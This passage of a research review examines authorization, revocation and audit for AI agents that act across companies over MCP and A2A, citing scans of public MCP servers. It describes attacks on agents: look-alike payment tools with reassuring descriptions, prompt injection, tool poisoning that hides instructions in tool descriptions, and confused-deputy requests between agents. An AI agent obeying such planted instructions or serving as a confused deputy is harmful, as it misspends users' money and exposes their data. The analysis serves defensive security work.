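calls after revocation ≤ calls per second × the shorter of (time until the next list, time until the token expires)

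Tokens that last one minute would reduce the 6,000 calls to 1,200, and a new list every ten seconds would reduce them to 200. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) calls it "extremely hard or even impossible" to revoke a token that the receiver checks entirely offline, and suggests five-minute tokens as a compromise. But agents have to renew short-lived tokens, which they can do only while the issuer is online. If A's server fails for ten minutes, an agent with five-minute tokens will stop working even though C never calls A.

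Under R7, C sets a maximum age for the list and refuses requests once the list is older than that. This limits the damage from a revoked token, but anyone who can cut C off from A's list can then block Dana's legitimate bookings. Reece would let the maximum age depend on what is at stake. C might accept an hour-old list for a fare search but require one from the last ten seconds for a payment.

Other designs keep a server involved. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents*, an IETF draft from July 2026, builds on token exchange and provides real-time cascading revocation, so withdrawing one grant also withdraws those derived from it. *AgentCap* (2026) checks revocation at every step of the chain and never relies on an earlier result. An online check seems the better choice for payments. Shops commonly contact the card issuer before they accept a card, and in one of Prakash's tests, two agents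 spent an average of 2.7 seconds waiting for their AI models during a single delegated task, so another tenth of a second would hardly be noticeable. The case for offline checks is stronger where calls are quick and frequent, or where A shouldn't learn about each one.

### Approval at the moment of payment

A might require Dana to approve any purchase above $400, whatever limit her assistant has. Inside A, the login system could prompt her for approval. Across three companies, B's agent must be unable to drop the requirement, and C must be able to verify that she approved this exact payment. Under R10, C must also refuse the payment if it doesn't understand the requirement.

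Each approval should work only once, but only a payment that C admits should use it up. If a refused payment also counted, B's agent could use up Dana's approval by asking for $431 instead of $430. Each time it did this, Dana would have to approve the flight again, and C's log would contain only correct refusals.

A signed approval can prove what the system committed to show Dana, and separate evidence might establish that her screen displayed it. Neither can prove that she read or understood it, so consent fatigue remains a problem even if the cryptography works.

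Reece includes reports from the developers of two early implementations, EMILIA and OASNT. Both can tie an approval to one exact action and limit it to a single use, but neither fully carries the approval requirement along the chain. OASNT keeps the requirement in the receiving service's settings, so C would ask for Dana's approval only if C had chosen to. Reece suspects current token formats are the obstacle, though two projects assessed by their own developers are weak evidence for that.

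### First contact with an unknown company

All the signature checks assume that C has A's real public key. Reece distinguishes acquiring a key from knowing whose it is. Acquiring one is easy, since A can publish it on its website. But a fraudster can register a similar web address and publish a key there. If C used that key, the signatures would all be valid, but they would be evidence that the fraudster, rather than A, had authorised the payment.

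AIP requires each published identity document to carry a signature made with the agent's own key. Prakash argues that this exposes a forged document if someone hijacks the web address. That helps if C already knows the real key, but on first contact a hijacker could replace both the key and the signature.

Rampalli checks two designs, one of them Rampalli's own, against R1 to R9. Neither solves first contact for high-consequence actions between companies that share no trusted party or recorded history. For less serious actions, C might accept a key that has been in a public log for some time, or one from a web address that A can prove it controls. But C would then rely on whoever runs the log or issues website certificates.

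Reece acknowledges that no mechanism removes this problem, but argues that a pair of companies faces it only once. After C has accepted A's first key, A can sign each new key with the previous one.

Companies could also handle the risk through contracts. C probably already has a contract with B, and could charge B and leave B to collect the money from A. C would then have little need to verify A's authority. But B would have to accept the risk, and A would still have no technical guarantee that anyone respects its $500 limit.

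### Credentials outside the chain

Suppose Dana saved the firm's card with B last year. B's agent can ignore the $500 token and charge $900 to the saved card. This extra access is called ambient authority, and can include passwords, open sessions and stored keys. Reece's requirements assume the agent has no such access for the actions they govern. If it does, C can confirm that the delegation it received was valid, but not that the delegation controlled the payment.

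Shared logins are therefore even more harmful across companies. If the assistant runs under Dana's login, it may be able to approve its own purchase, and no signature can prove that she and the assistant acted separately. Company A could run the assistant in an environment without other credentials, and services could refuse ordinary logins from agents, though they would first have to recognise them as agents. Reece treats both remedies as necessary but outside the draft's scope.

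These checks also do not stop prompt injection. An attacker could trick B's agent into buying the wrong flight for $480, and the chain would still pass every check.

### How two token designs compare

Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) uses an existing token format called Biscuit for longer delegation chains. The token's first block contains the original permissions, budget and expiry. Each agent that delegates adds a signed block with the recipient, the narrower permissions and the purpose. The last agent may add a block that records the result and cost. The table compares AIP and Asor's design with Reece's requirements.

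| Requirement | AIP | Asor's design |
|---|---|---|
| R1: attenuation | Yes | Yes |
| R2: no prior agreement | Gets keys from web addresses, but first contact remains a problem | Assumes C already has A's key |
| R3: no callback | Yes, if C has stored A's key | Yes |
| R4: proof of possession | Not in the token itself | Yes, through DPoP |
| R5: unchanged principal | The first signature protects the identity that started the chain, which may be a system and not a person | No check along the chain |
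| R6: principal's own rights | Not specified | Not specified |
| R7: revocation | Tokens last under an hour, with no enforced revocation list | Stored lists, with no set maximum age |
| R8: joint audit | Signed chain, with optional results that the agent reports about itself | Signed chain |
| R9: existing formats | Works with MCP, A2A and ordinary web requests | Uses OAuth formats |
| R10: human approval | Not specified | Not specified |

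Asor gives no measurements of overhead, but Prakash's tests suggest that checking a chain adds little. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes, and a chain of five took less than a millisecond to verify. In a test with two agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of a 2.75-second task, or 0.086%. Prakash ran the tests on one computer, so the results exclude network delays between companies. Even so, computing time evidently isn't what stops companies from checking each other's delegations.

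Prakash also tried six kinds of attack 100 times each, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts, though repeating an attack adds little evidence when the check gives the same answer every time. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds, including forgery and the use of a tool outside the agent's permissions. It missed a chain longer than the first block allowed and a delegation with no stated purpose, because the rules against both are new in AIP. The tests did not include a false company making first contact. They also left out the use of a stolen token before it expires, which Prakash acknowledges AIP can't prevent by itself.

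## What do the protocols that connect agents leave out?

Company C could more easily check Dana's $430 flight if the request included standard evidence of her authority. MCP and A2A don't define such evidence, and they leave most questions of trust to other standards or to the companies involved. Smaller protocols have different gaps.

### Six protocols compared

MCP and A2A both changed substantially in 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) describes the July revision of MCP, which removed sessions, so each request is now self-contained. A client should give its name and version with every request, but this isn't required, and nothing proves the name is genuine. A2A reached version 1.0 in March and 1.0.1 in May.

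The Agent Communication Protocol (ACP), from IBM Research, lets agents exchange proposals and counter-offers. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) helps agents find each other without a central registry. It uses decentralised identifiers (DIDs), which holders prove they control with a private key. Agora lets agents negotiate their own message format and record it in a shared "protocol document". ERC-8004 is a draft standard for registers of agents on the Ethereum blockchain. The table's entries for these four come mainly from two comparisons, *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) and *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026).

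| Protocol | What it connects | How it identifies a party | Where authorization comes from | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP (July 2026) | AI applications to tools and data | Servers by address; clients by OAuth identifier, or only by a name they report themselves | OAuth, which is optional; local servers take credentials from their surroundings | No log of its own; optional trace identifiers |
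| A2A 1.0.1 (May 2026) | Agents to other agents | An agent card, with an optional signature; callers by credentials outside the message | Each agent's own rules | Task identifiers, states and results |
| ACP | Agents that negotiate with each other | Roles in a conversation, such as sender or mediator | No mechanism in Kang and Diponegoro's account | Message history, with no protection against tampering |
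| ANP | Agents on different networks | DIDs | Each agent's description states its login requirements; little on access control | No audit record |
| Agora | Agents that agree on their own format | Names that agents choose, with optional proof | Roles that arise during negotiation | Protocol documents |
| ERC-8004 | Agents to public registers | Blockchain addresses | Outside its scope | Registrations, feedback and validators' verdicts, on a blockchain |

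Proof of an agent's identity doesn't show what the agent is allowed to do. B's booking agent could have a DID, a signed card and an excellent reputation on a blockchain, and C would still not know whether A had let it spend $430. An A2A card can list the scopes that each skill requires, but another company may not know what those scopes cover.

The number of protocols may be shrinking. *A2A Protocol Tech Update* (2026), a brief bulletin from March, lists the integration of IBM's ACP into A2A.

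### Twelve weaknesses in four protocols

Anbiaee and colleagues, from the University of New Brunswick and Mastercard, compared MCP, A2A, Agora and ANP in February 2026. They listed twelve weaknesses, four for each stage of a system's life: setting it up, running it and updating it. Examples include weak identity checks, tokens that components can reuse, and credentials that stay valid after an update. For each protocol, they rated the likelihood (L) and impact (I) of each weakness from 1 to 3 and multiplied the two:

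R = L × I

A result of 1 or 2 is a low risk, 3 or 4 is medium, and 6 or 9 is high. A likely weakness with a moderate impact counts as high, since 3 × 2 = 6.

Of the four protocols, MCP and Agora had the highest risk. Anyone can publish an MCP server under a name that resembles a trusted one, and Agora's agents name themselves. A2A's risk was mostly in between because OAuth limits what an attacker can do with one stolen token. ANP had the lowest risk during setup because of its decentralized identifiers (DIDs), but none of the four had a low risk throughout.

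These ratings are expert judgments based on the protocols' designs, not on records of attacks. ANP may also have scored better partly because few security analyses of it have been published. Some details are out of date. The comparison treats A2A's agent cards as unsigned, but Ghumare notes that A2A added an optional signature field in July 2025 and that version 1.0 specifies how to sign and verify a card, though publishers still don't have to sign.

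The researchers also tested one weakness of MCP. They connected a client to two servers that offered tools with the same name, one from a bank's approved payment provider and one from an attacker. The client had to authorise a payment through the approved provider. When it chose the first matching tool on its list, it used the attacker's tool in all 100 trials if the attacker's server came first, and in none of 100 if the approved provider's did. When it compared the tools' descriptions with the task, it used the attacker's tool in all 100 trials because the attacker had added reassuring words to its description. When the descriptions were identical and the client chose at random, it used the attacker's tool in 52 trials.

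The results of 0 and 100 follow from the selection rules, and 52 is about what a coin toss would give. The researchers wrote the client themselves, and a real product could avoid the problem by labelling each tool with its server. The experiment therefore shows that MCP permits this mistake, but not how often products make it. MCP's rule that each token works at only one server wouldn't prevent the attack, because the attacker doesn't need the honest provider's token to receive the payment details and return a false approval.

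A2A has a similar weakness. Ghumare describes "shadowing", in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address where clients send their work. A client that checks signatures can detect the change if it knows whose signature to expect.

### What goes wrong when protocols meet

Anbiaee and colleagues argue that combining protocols with different trust assumptions makes confusion, downgrade and relay attacks possible. They did not test the attacks or work through examples, but it is fairly easy to see how each could happen.

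Suppose travel company B runs a gateway that accepts both ANP and Agora. An ANP agent has to prove its identity with a key, while an Agora agent may just state a name. If the gateway copies both into one "sender" field, B's other software can't tell which senders have proved who they are. This allows a confusion attack, in which an impostor connects through Agora and is trusted as if it had passed ANP's identity check.

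In a downgrade attack, the attacker gets the other party to use the weaker option. B's gateway might prefer ANP but fall back on Agora for partners that don't support it. The attacker then only has to claim that it doesn't support ANP.

A relay attack forwards a genuine message to a system where it has a different meaning. The assistant might sign a request for the price of a room, and an attacker might pass it to a gateway that translates it into an order for the room. The signature would still be valid if it covered the hotel and dates but not the protocol or the purpose. Anbiaee and colleagues recommend that any translation between protocols preserve the sender's identity and capabilities and the message's origin, and tie the message to its intended protocol.

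Attackers may not need a faulty translation. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Hatami, Pham and colleagues, 2026) cites a warning from Li and colleagues about using A2A and MCP together. A compromised agent that can't reach a sensitive MCP tool may be able to use A2A to ask another agent that can. The second agent then becomes a confused deputy, even though both protocols have worked as specified.

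### From an A2A task to an MCP tool call

Even honest agents lose information when a request passes from A2A to MCP. Suppose Dana's assistant asks B's booking agent for two nights in Lisbon at no more than $200 a night. The booking agent uses a hotel reservation company's MCP server.

1. The assistant sends an A2A message containing the request in ordinary prose. Its token travels with the web request, outside the message.
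2. The booking agent checks the token and opens a task with its own identifier. A2A has no field in which the assistant can name the skill it wants, so the agent infers this from the prose.
3. The agent's model chooses a tool called "reserve room". The agent needs a new token for this server, because Model Context Protocol forbids clients to send a token from any authorization server other than the MCP server's own.
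4. The agent sends the MCP call, which contains the tool's name, the hotel, the dates and perhaps the agent's own name.
5. The server checks the new token and makes the reservation. The booking agent returns the confirmation to the assistant as an artifact.

| Information | In the A2A request | In the MCP call |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | A token for Dana or her assistant | A token for the booking agent, which need not mention Dana |
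| The job | Task and context identifiers | No standard field for them |
| The limit | "No more than $200 a night", in prose | Only the details that the model put into the call |
| Dana's approval | A pause in the task, if the agent asked for approval | No standard evidence that she approved |
| The operation | Not named | The name of the tool |

MCP rightly forbids the agent from forwarding the assistant's token, which the hotel company could misuse. Token exchange could put Dana's name in the new token, but neither protocol requires this. A reservation server that receives a call for a $900 room may therefore be able to verify only that the call came from a known booking agent.

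The lost approval is more surprising, because A2A lets the booking agent pause its task to request approval, for example if the room is non-refundable. Dana's assistant can then pause its own task and pass the question to her. AGNTCY points out that MCP's optional extension for long tasks has a separate "input required" state. Dana's single decision could appear under a different name in each protocol, with nothing linking the two records.

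AGNTCY proposes that the assistant declare the operation it wants in a standard field, such as "reserve room, this hotel only". The booking agent could then reject unsuitable work before it calls any tools. The declaration must only narrow the assistant's existing permissions, or an attacker could gain authority by declaring it. AGNTCY also proposes a signed object that ties Dana's approval to one task, one action and a short period. Both were still proposals in August 2026.

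Information is also lost on the way back, because A2A hides the booking agent's tools from the assistant by design. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists this "opaque execution" among its principles. Hiding the tools lets B keep its suppliers confidential, but Dana's assistant then can't tell whether the booking agent used the real reservation server or an impostor's.

Tracing can restore part of the record. MCP's July revision documents how to attach a trace identifier in the format of OpenTelemetry, a common standard for following a request through several programs. A2A's software libraries can also produce these traces. But Ghumare reports that developers complain about having to monitor each layer separately. A trace identifier is also unsigned, and any company along the way can change or drop it. It would help an engineer find out why a booking failed but would be weak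 evidence in a dispute over who ordered it.

### Human escalation and audit

In June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro assessed every protocol in the first table except Agora against six requirements for groups of agents that make decisions together. They marked a requirement as supported if the protocol's specification met it fully, partial if the specification met some of it, and absent if the specification contained nothing relevant.

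Two of the six, voting and the preservation of dissent, are not security requirements. Dana's firm needs to know who authorised a payment, not how a committee of agents voted on it. MCP's overall score of 1 out of 12 is therefore a poor measure of its security. Human escalation and audit are more relevant to security.

To support human escalation, a protocol must define when and how a decision goes to a person. Kang and Diponegoro marked this absent from all five protocols. That seems too harsh on A2A, since the version they examined, 1.0.1, lets agents pass a request for authorization up to a person. It doesn't define what should trigger the request, such as a payment above $400, so "partial" would fit their own rule better. They also considered MCP's elicitation feature but decided that asking a user for information is different from referring a decision to someone with authority. That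 distinction is reasonable, though in Dana's case the user and the person with authority may be the same.

The audit criterion was a record that reveals tampering and lets an investigator reconstruct the decision. ERC-8004 got a partial mark because a blockchain is hard to alter unnoticed. However, ERC-8004 doesn't define which events to record. MCP got a partial mark for its sessions and structured responses. A month later, MCP's maintainers removed the sessions and deprecated its logging feature, recommending OpenTelemetry instead. A2A has an optional Traceability extension that gives related events a shared identifier but no protection against tampering.

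A feature missing from a specification may still exist in products. Kang and Diponegoro mention Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore, which supports A2A's agent cards and has its own authorization rules and audit log. If Dana's assistant and the calendar service both ran on it, her employer might have all the records it needed. But a good product can't fully replace a shared standard for security interoperability, because C couldn't rely on that log unless Amazon's customer chose to share it and C had some reason to believe it was complete.

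### Why the designers left security to other standards

Many of these gaps in A2A are deliberate. According to AGNTCY, the A2A specification explicitly lets each agent define its own authorization boundaries. Both A2A and MCP rely on OAuth to control access and on HTTPS, the web's standard encryption, to protect messages in transit.

One advantage of this approach is that many companies already run OAuth login systems and employ people who understand them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reports that MCP servers can now connect to company login systems such as Microsoft Entra and Okta without workarounds. A protocol that prescribed permissions would also have to suit both a hospital and a hobbyist's calendar, and its designers would probably get some of those permissions wrong.

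Improvements to OAuth can also close gaps in the agent protocols. Normally, someone has to register Dana's assistant with each partner before it can request tokens there. Under a draft standard called Client ID Metadata Documents, the assistant's identifier is a web address where its publisher lists its details and public keys. A partner's authorization server can read these without anyone registering the assistant first. MCP now recommends this method, but the partner still has to decide whether to trust the publisher.

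The designers' argument is weaker when the two parties belong to different companies. Zou and colleagues point out that an HTTPS certificate ties a key to a web domain but doesn't show who built the agent, what code it runs or who authorised its use. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* (Lin, 2026) lists what operators must still do themselves, including validating credentials, choosing which cards to trust and restricting which outside agents their own agents can reach. Two companies could do all of this well and still have no common way to express a spending limit or cancel it.

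Reusing OAuth also takes work. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports in its July release announcement that authorization takes up most of the time developers spend on integration.

### Trust layers on top

Several groups want to add the missing checks without replacing MCP or A2A. The most ambitious proposal is Zou and colleagues' InterSAGE, which has four layers:

- **Identity.** Each agent has a card with separate signatures for its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. An attacker who breaks into the operator's systems can't pass off different code as the original.
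- **Discovery.** Agents can't simply describe their own skills. Whoever supplies a skill or tool signs a credential for it, and the credential works only for the agent it names.
- **Trust negotiation.** The developer sets an outer limit on the agent's authority, and each later stage can only narrow it.
- **Accountability.** The agent signs a chained record of its actions with a key that the operating system's kernel protects.

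The discovery layer could help against the attack in the payment experiment, because the attacker could copy the honest tool's name and description but not the provider's signature. The client would still have to know which provider it wanted, so first contact with an unknown company remains difficult.

InterSAGE is mostly a plan. Zou and colleagues call their work a positioning paper and leave proofs, performance tests and experience from real use to later publications. They give detailed protocols for only five of InterSAGE's nine security functions. Accountability is among the other four, so the design is least developed in an area where MCP and A2A are also weak. An earlier system by the same group kept its records on a blockchain, but the delays, fees and need for a shared ledger limited where companies could use it.

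Microsoft's AgentMesh is more conventional. According to Zou and colleagues, Microsoft calls it "SSL for AI agents" in its documentation, after the forerunner of the encryption that HTTPS uses. It gives agents SPIFFE workload identities, checks their actions against a policy as they run, and translates between A2A, MCP and a third protocol. Zou and colleagues, whose InterSAGE is a rival system, object that a mistake in the policy could silently give an agent more authority, whereas InterSAGE's signed limits would still hold. However, an administrator can correct a central policy at once, while an overly generous signed limit stays in force until it expires or somebody revokes it.

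Inside one company, a layer such as AgentMesh probably reduces fragmentation, because administrators can write one policy for both MCP and A2A. Between companies, such layers may increase it. A firm that uses AgentMesh has no obvious way to check an InterSAGE identity card, and AGNTCY has its own "agent badge". Each pair of incompatible layers needs a translator, so three layers need three translators and ten would need 45. A confusion attack could occur at any of them. Unless companies settle on one layer or a common format, their identity systems will be incompatible even if their message formats no longer are.

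### One protocol for everyone?

The protocols have started to consolidate. In August 2026 A2A joined MCP at the Agentic AI Foundation, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026). The foundation still treats them as separate standards, A2A for agents and MCP for tools. But having both at one foundation should make it easier to agree on how a task identifier or an approval passes from one to the other.

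A common protocol can spread a security fix quickly. Before July, MCP's rules did not prevent a mix-up attack, in which a client that uses several authorization servers sends a code from a legitimate server to a malicious one. Under the new rules, an authorization server should include its name in its reply, and the client must check any name it receives before using the code. The maintainers updated the main libraries for four programming languages on the day of the release. Developers download MCP's main libraries nearly half a billion times a month, so one fix can reach many systems. However, if a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will, the client proceeds without the check.

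An omission can spread in the same way. The security company Mindgard compared the proposal for MCP's long-running tasks with the published text and found that the proposal requires servers to check authorization on every request about a task, but the published security section omits this rule. According to the proposal itself, the published version is authoritative. A developer who follows the published version could build a server that checks whether a caller has a valid token but not whether the task belongs to that caller. A2A does require an access check on every task operation, so in this case having two protocols limits the gap to one of them.

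Even a single protocol exists in several versions. A2A's JavaScript library reached version 1.0 four months after the specification did, and the project's libraries can still communicate with agents that use version 0.3. MCP keeps deprecated features for at least a year. This backward compatibility gives companies time to update, but it also keeps older, sometimes weaker options available that an attacker could try to make their systems use.

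When a protocol has several independent libraries, a programming error in one doesn't affect the others, but a mistake in the specification will appear in every library that follows it. That is a good reason to keep the common part small and have many people review it. But company C can read A's spending limits and revocations only if both companies use the same format, so for these, a shared format seems worth the risk that a flaw in it would affect everyone who uses it.

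## How well secured are the agent connections already in use?

MCP makes authorization optional, so whoever runs a remote MCP server decides whether callers must log in. Researchers who contacted servers on the public internet found that many have no login and many of the rest have a faulty one, although the percentages depend heavily on which servers each study reached.

### Eight thousand public servers

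In the largest of these studies, from May 2026, Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of MCP using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines that index internet-connected machines, and found 28,715 candidate addresses. They sent each one the request that opens an MCP connection, and 7,973 replied as a working MCP server would. They checked 100 of these by hand and found one mistake.

| What the server required | Servers | Share |
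|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Anyone who finds one of the 3,233 open servers can use its tools. Zhou and colleagues looked at a random selection of them, and most were tests or demonstrations that did not appear to hold sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use. It would have given any caller more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or office addresses. The researchers don't give the size of their selection, so readers can't use it to estimate how many open servers are dangerous. Some probably don't need a login because they only offer public information, such as weather forecasts.

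The 7,973 servers also include duplicates. The researchers examined 1,118 of them more closely and discarded 387 as redundant, for example because one operator was running several copies. If copies are as common in the full set, a few operators could have shifted the percentages noticeably.

### How automatic registration became a weakness

OAuth should be the strongest of the three arrangements, but the authorization server normally needs an application's identifier and return address before anyone can log in. Registering applications by hand works for a service with a few dozen partners. But MCP clients include desktop applications, code editors and command-line tools, and any of these may need to connect to a server whose operator has never heard of it. Connecting each of 50 clients to each of 1,000 servers would require 50,000 registrations.

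Dynamic client registration, an OAuth extension from 2015, automates this step, so nobody at either company has to do anything. The assistant sends its name and return address to the authorization server, which replies with an identifier, and Dana can log in a few seconds later. Of the 2,428 servers with OAuth, 1,118 advertised this feature.

The weakness is that nobody checks a new application when it registers. If the authorization server accepts any return address, an impostor can register its own under the name of an application that Dana trusts. If Dana then approves what looks like a normal request, the server sends her authorization code to the impostor. PKCE doesn't prevent this, because it protects a login that the honest assistant started, and the impostor started this one.

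Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers in depth, and 114 of them accepted any return address from an anonymous caller. Twelve accepted an identifier that nobody had registered. At least one of these flaws was present in 115 (96.6%). The researchers obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for unchecked return addresses.

It is debatable whether this is a programming mistake or the feature working as intended. Dynamic registration is meant to admit unknown applications, and an honest new assistant looks much like an impostor. Zhou and colleagues recommend that servers accept only certain patterns of return address, or require evidence of who made the client. Strict rules would keep out some honest newcomers, whose developers would have to go back to asking each service for permission. The researchers also favour Client ID Metadata Documents,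 which MCP now recommends. An impostor could still publish one at its own web address, but would find it harder to pose as someone else.

Dana's last protection is the consent page, where she might notice an unfamiliar return address. On 72 of the 119 servers, the page didn't show the return address.

### Nine missing checks

Zhou and colleagues sorted the flaws into nine types. Each can be described as a check that the software failed to make during a login.

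| Missing or weak check | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Is this return address acceptable for a new application? | 114 |
| Does the login use PKCE in its secure form? | 81 |
| Can the user see where the code will go? | 72 |
| Does the return address match the registered one? | 28 |
| Has anyone registered this application? | 12 |
| If the first of two linked logins uses PKCE, does the second? | 12 |
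| Has anyone altered the return details in a linked login? | 7 |
| Has somebody already used this code? | 6 |
| Does this reply belong to a login that the user started? | 3 |

Every server had at least one flaw. Zhou and colleagues report 325 flaws, although their counts for the nine types add up to 335, a discrepancy too small to matter much. They confirmed the flaws by hand after their software had raised 54 false alarms, but they did not open real users' accounts. A flaw in the table therefore means that a check was missing, not that an attacker had exploited it.

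The 119 servers are not a representative sample of MCP servers, or even of those with OAuth. The researchers kept only servers with dynamic registration, because they would have had to register with the others manually, one at a time, so the 96.6% figure doesn't apply to the other 1,310 OAuth servers. They then discarded the 387 redundant servers, 316 behind strict company access controls, 207 that failed to connect or run, and 89 for smaller reasons. Leaving out the 316 was unavoidable, but it probably removed some of the best-protected servers.

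OAuth implementations outside MCP are often faulty too. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and researchers could weaken PKCE at 43% of the providers that supported it. The MCP figure of 81 out of 119, or 68%, is worse than that 43%, particularly as MCP requires PKCE. But an OAuth specialist would be less surprised than most readers by a finding that every server has some flaw.

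### Two logins that have to match

On 81 of the 119 servers, one connection involves two authorizations. Suppose Dana's assistant uses a scheduling company's MCP server, which gets her appointments from the calendar service. The assistant needs a token for the scheduling server, and that server needs its own token for the calendar. In OAuth's terms, the scheduling server is the resource server in the first authorization and the client in the second.

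Dana may see a single login, but the scheduling company has to track which calendar approval belongs to which assistant. If it mixes them up, someone else's assistant could gain access to her calendar.

Forty of the 81 servers kept track by sending the details through the user's browser. They put the assistant's return address in OAuth's "state" field, which should come back unchanged at the end of a login. Seven servers didn't check that the address was unchanged, so an attacker who altered it could receive the code. A simple fix is for the server to store the address itself and send only a random reference through the browser.

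In a different mismatch, twelve servers required PKCE from the assistant but didn't use it in their own requests to the service behind them. The calendar service can't check what the scheduling company requires of assistants, and the assistant can't check how the scheduling company logs in to the calendar. Each connection might pass its own security review. This is a small version of company C's problem with Dana's flight, and it arises even when both connections use the same standard.

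### Why a second study found much less OAuth

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026), an independent researcher, tested both the logins on MCP servers and what the servers' tools would do. Padilla scanned for servers four times between 15 and 24 July 2026, using eleven sources that included certificate records, code repositories and MCP directories. The scans confirmed 640 servers. Padilla tested 414 of them and found that 380 (91.8%) had no OAuth.

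This figure and the 40.55% in the earlier study measure different things, because a server that accepts an API key has no OAuth but isn't open to everyone. In the data from Zhou and colleagues, the share without OAuth is 40.55% + 29.00% = 69.55%, so the gap on that measure is about 22 percentage points.

Much of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla chose servers. Padilla confirmed a server only if it accepted the opening request, and did not test servers that replied with an authentication error. This would have excluded many servers with OAuth, which normally reject a call without a token. The 91.8% is better read as a figure for servers that accept an opening request without authentication.

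Padilla also found that 106 of the 464 servers in the 21 July scan, or 23%, let anyone use their tools without a credential. On this measure, Padilla's servers look better than those in the earlier study.

A third sample shows that the measured rate of authentication can depend on which servers are included. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, reached 76 servers listed in two directories. Of the 56 hosted by Smithery, a commercial platform, 53 required authentication, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts its own OAuth login in front of the servers it hosts, so their developers don't have to build one. Overall, 83% of the servers required authentication, but giving the two groups equal weight would lower the figure to 72%.

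Smithery's approach is encouraging, since one company can protect many servers whose developers might not have secured them. But it also makes the servers harder to inspect. Sohail could list the tools of only seven servers without logging in, and none of those seven was on Smithery. A company that wants to check a Smithery server's tools for hidden instructions may first need an account.

### What Padilla's tests found

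Padilla reported 68 vulnerabilities to the developers, having verified all of them alone. One was an SQL injection flaw in a document-search server, which the developer has since fixed. Nineteen of the reports were public when the study appeared. The other 49 were still confidential to give developers time to respond, so outsiders could not yet check them.

The confirmed servers also offered 687 tools that appeared to run operating system commands and required no login. Such a tool could let a stranger control the machine. However, Padilla identified the tools mainly from their names and descriptions, and a handful of servers could account for a large share of them.

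Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone on 24 July. Padilla attributes this to temporary test deployments, restarts and developers' laptops going offline, so some of the 193 may have come back later. A short-lived server gives attackers little time, but it may also disappear before a researcher can warn its owner, and the same faulty code can return at another address. The servers that Padilla rated critical were more likely to stay online, with only 9 of 41 (22%) gone after the same three days.

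### Reading the code instead

Researchers can also search servers' code for weaknesses without contacting the servers. This method can cover many servers, but its main drawback is false alarms. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) copied the whole official MCP registry in August 2026, when it listed 21,643 servers, and obtained code for 14,353 of them. A program searched the code for 31 patterns that suggest a weakness.

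The most common problem was code that exposes a server to the network without authentication, for example by accepting connections from any machine or switching the login off. The program flagged 1,373 servers for this, or 9.57%. Kraishan then examined 42 of the flagged cases by hand and judged 30 to be real, which lowers the estimate:

9.57% × 30/42 ≈ 6.8%

Command injection occurs when a server passes a caller's text to the operating system as a command. Only 7 of 42 suspected cases were real, which lowered the estimated rate from 1.06% to 0.18%. Correcting for false cases also lowered the estimated share of servers with a high-severity weakness from 11.1% to about 7.6%. Kraishan was the only person judging the cases, but few comparable studies make any such correction.

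Kraishan's 6.8% is compatible with the finding that 40.55% of live servers had no login. Many programs in the registry run only on their users' own computers, where a login may be unnecessary. A developer can also take code with no risky settings and put it online without protection.

The studies disagree more seriously about tool poisoning, in which somebody hides instructions to the model in a tool's description. Kraishan found no cases in 14,353 servers. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2025 code study by Hasan and colleagues that found it in 5.5% of 1,899 servers, and Padilla's software flagged 47 of 414 live servers, or 11%. Kraishan's pattern matching would miss disguised instructions, while Padilla describes counts like the 47 as estimates that may change. Nobody has a reliable rate, but the higher figures deserve some suspicion because hand-checking greatly reduced some of Kraishan's numbers.

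Kraishan's most worrying result concerns servers that change after people have started to trust them. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. If Dana's firm approved a calendar server in May, the same name could lead to another company's machine in June, and MCP would not notify her assistant. Most of these moves are surely routine, but neither the registry nor the assistant can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the registry keeps no record of changes to a server's tools. Kraishan suggests requiring the user's consent again when a server changes host.

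Users also cannot rely on popularity to pick a safe server, because a project's number of GitHub stars had almost no correlation with the number of weaknesses in its code. A better warning sign was a change to a server's listing, such as a rewritten description, while its identifiers stayed the same. Servers with such changes had about three times the odds of a high-severity weakness.

### What companies report about their own agents

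None of these studies could reach servers inside private company networks. Evidence about those servers comes mostly from surveys, often paid for by companies that sell identity software.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports on a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals by the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions. Of the respondents, 43% said their organisation's agents identified themselves through shared service accounts, 36% said agents had their own identity, and 31% said agents acted under an employee's identity. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third didn't know how often their organisation replaced its agents' credentials.

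These answers fit NIST's complaints about shared logins and long-lived keys, and they are fairly believable because respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own bad habits. Answers that require a judgement are less reliable. In Baron's survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions back to whoever or whatever started them. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) also ran a survey of 285 professionals a few months earlier, in which only 28% could do so reliably. Strata Identity, another seller of identity software, paid for that earlier survey.

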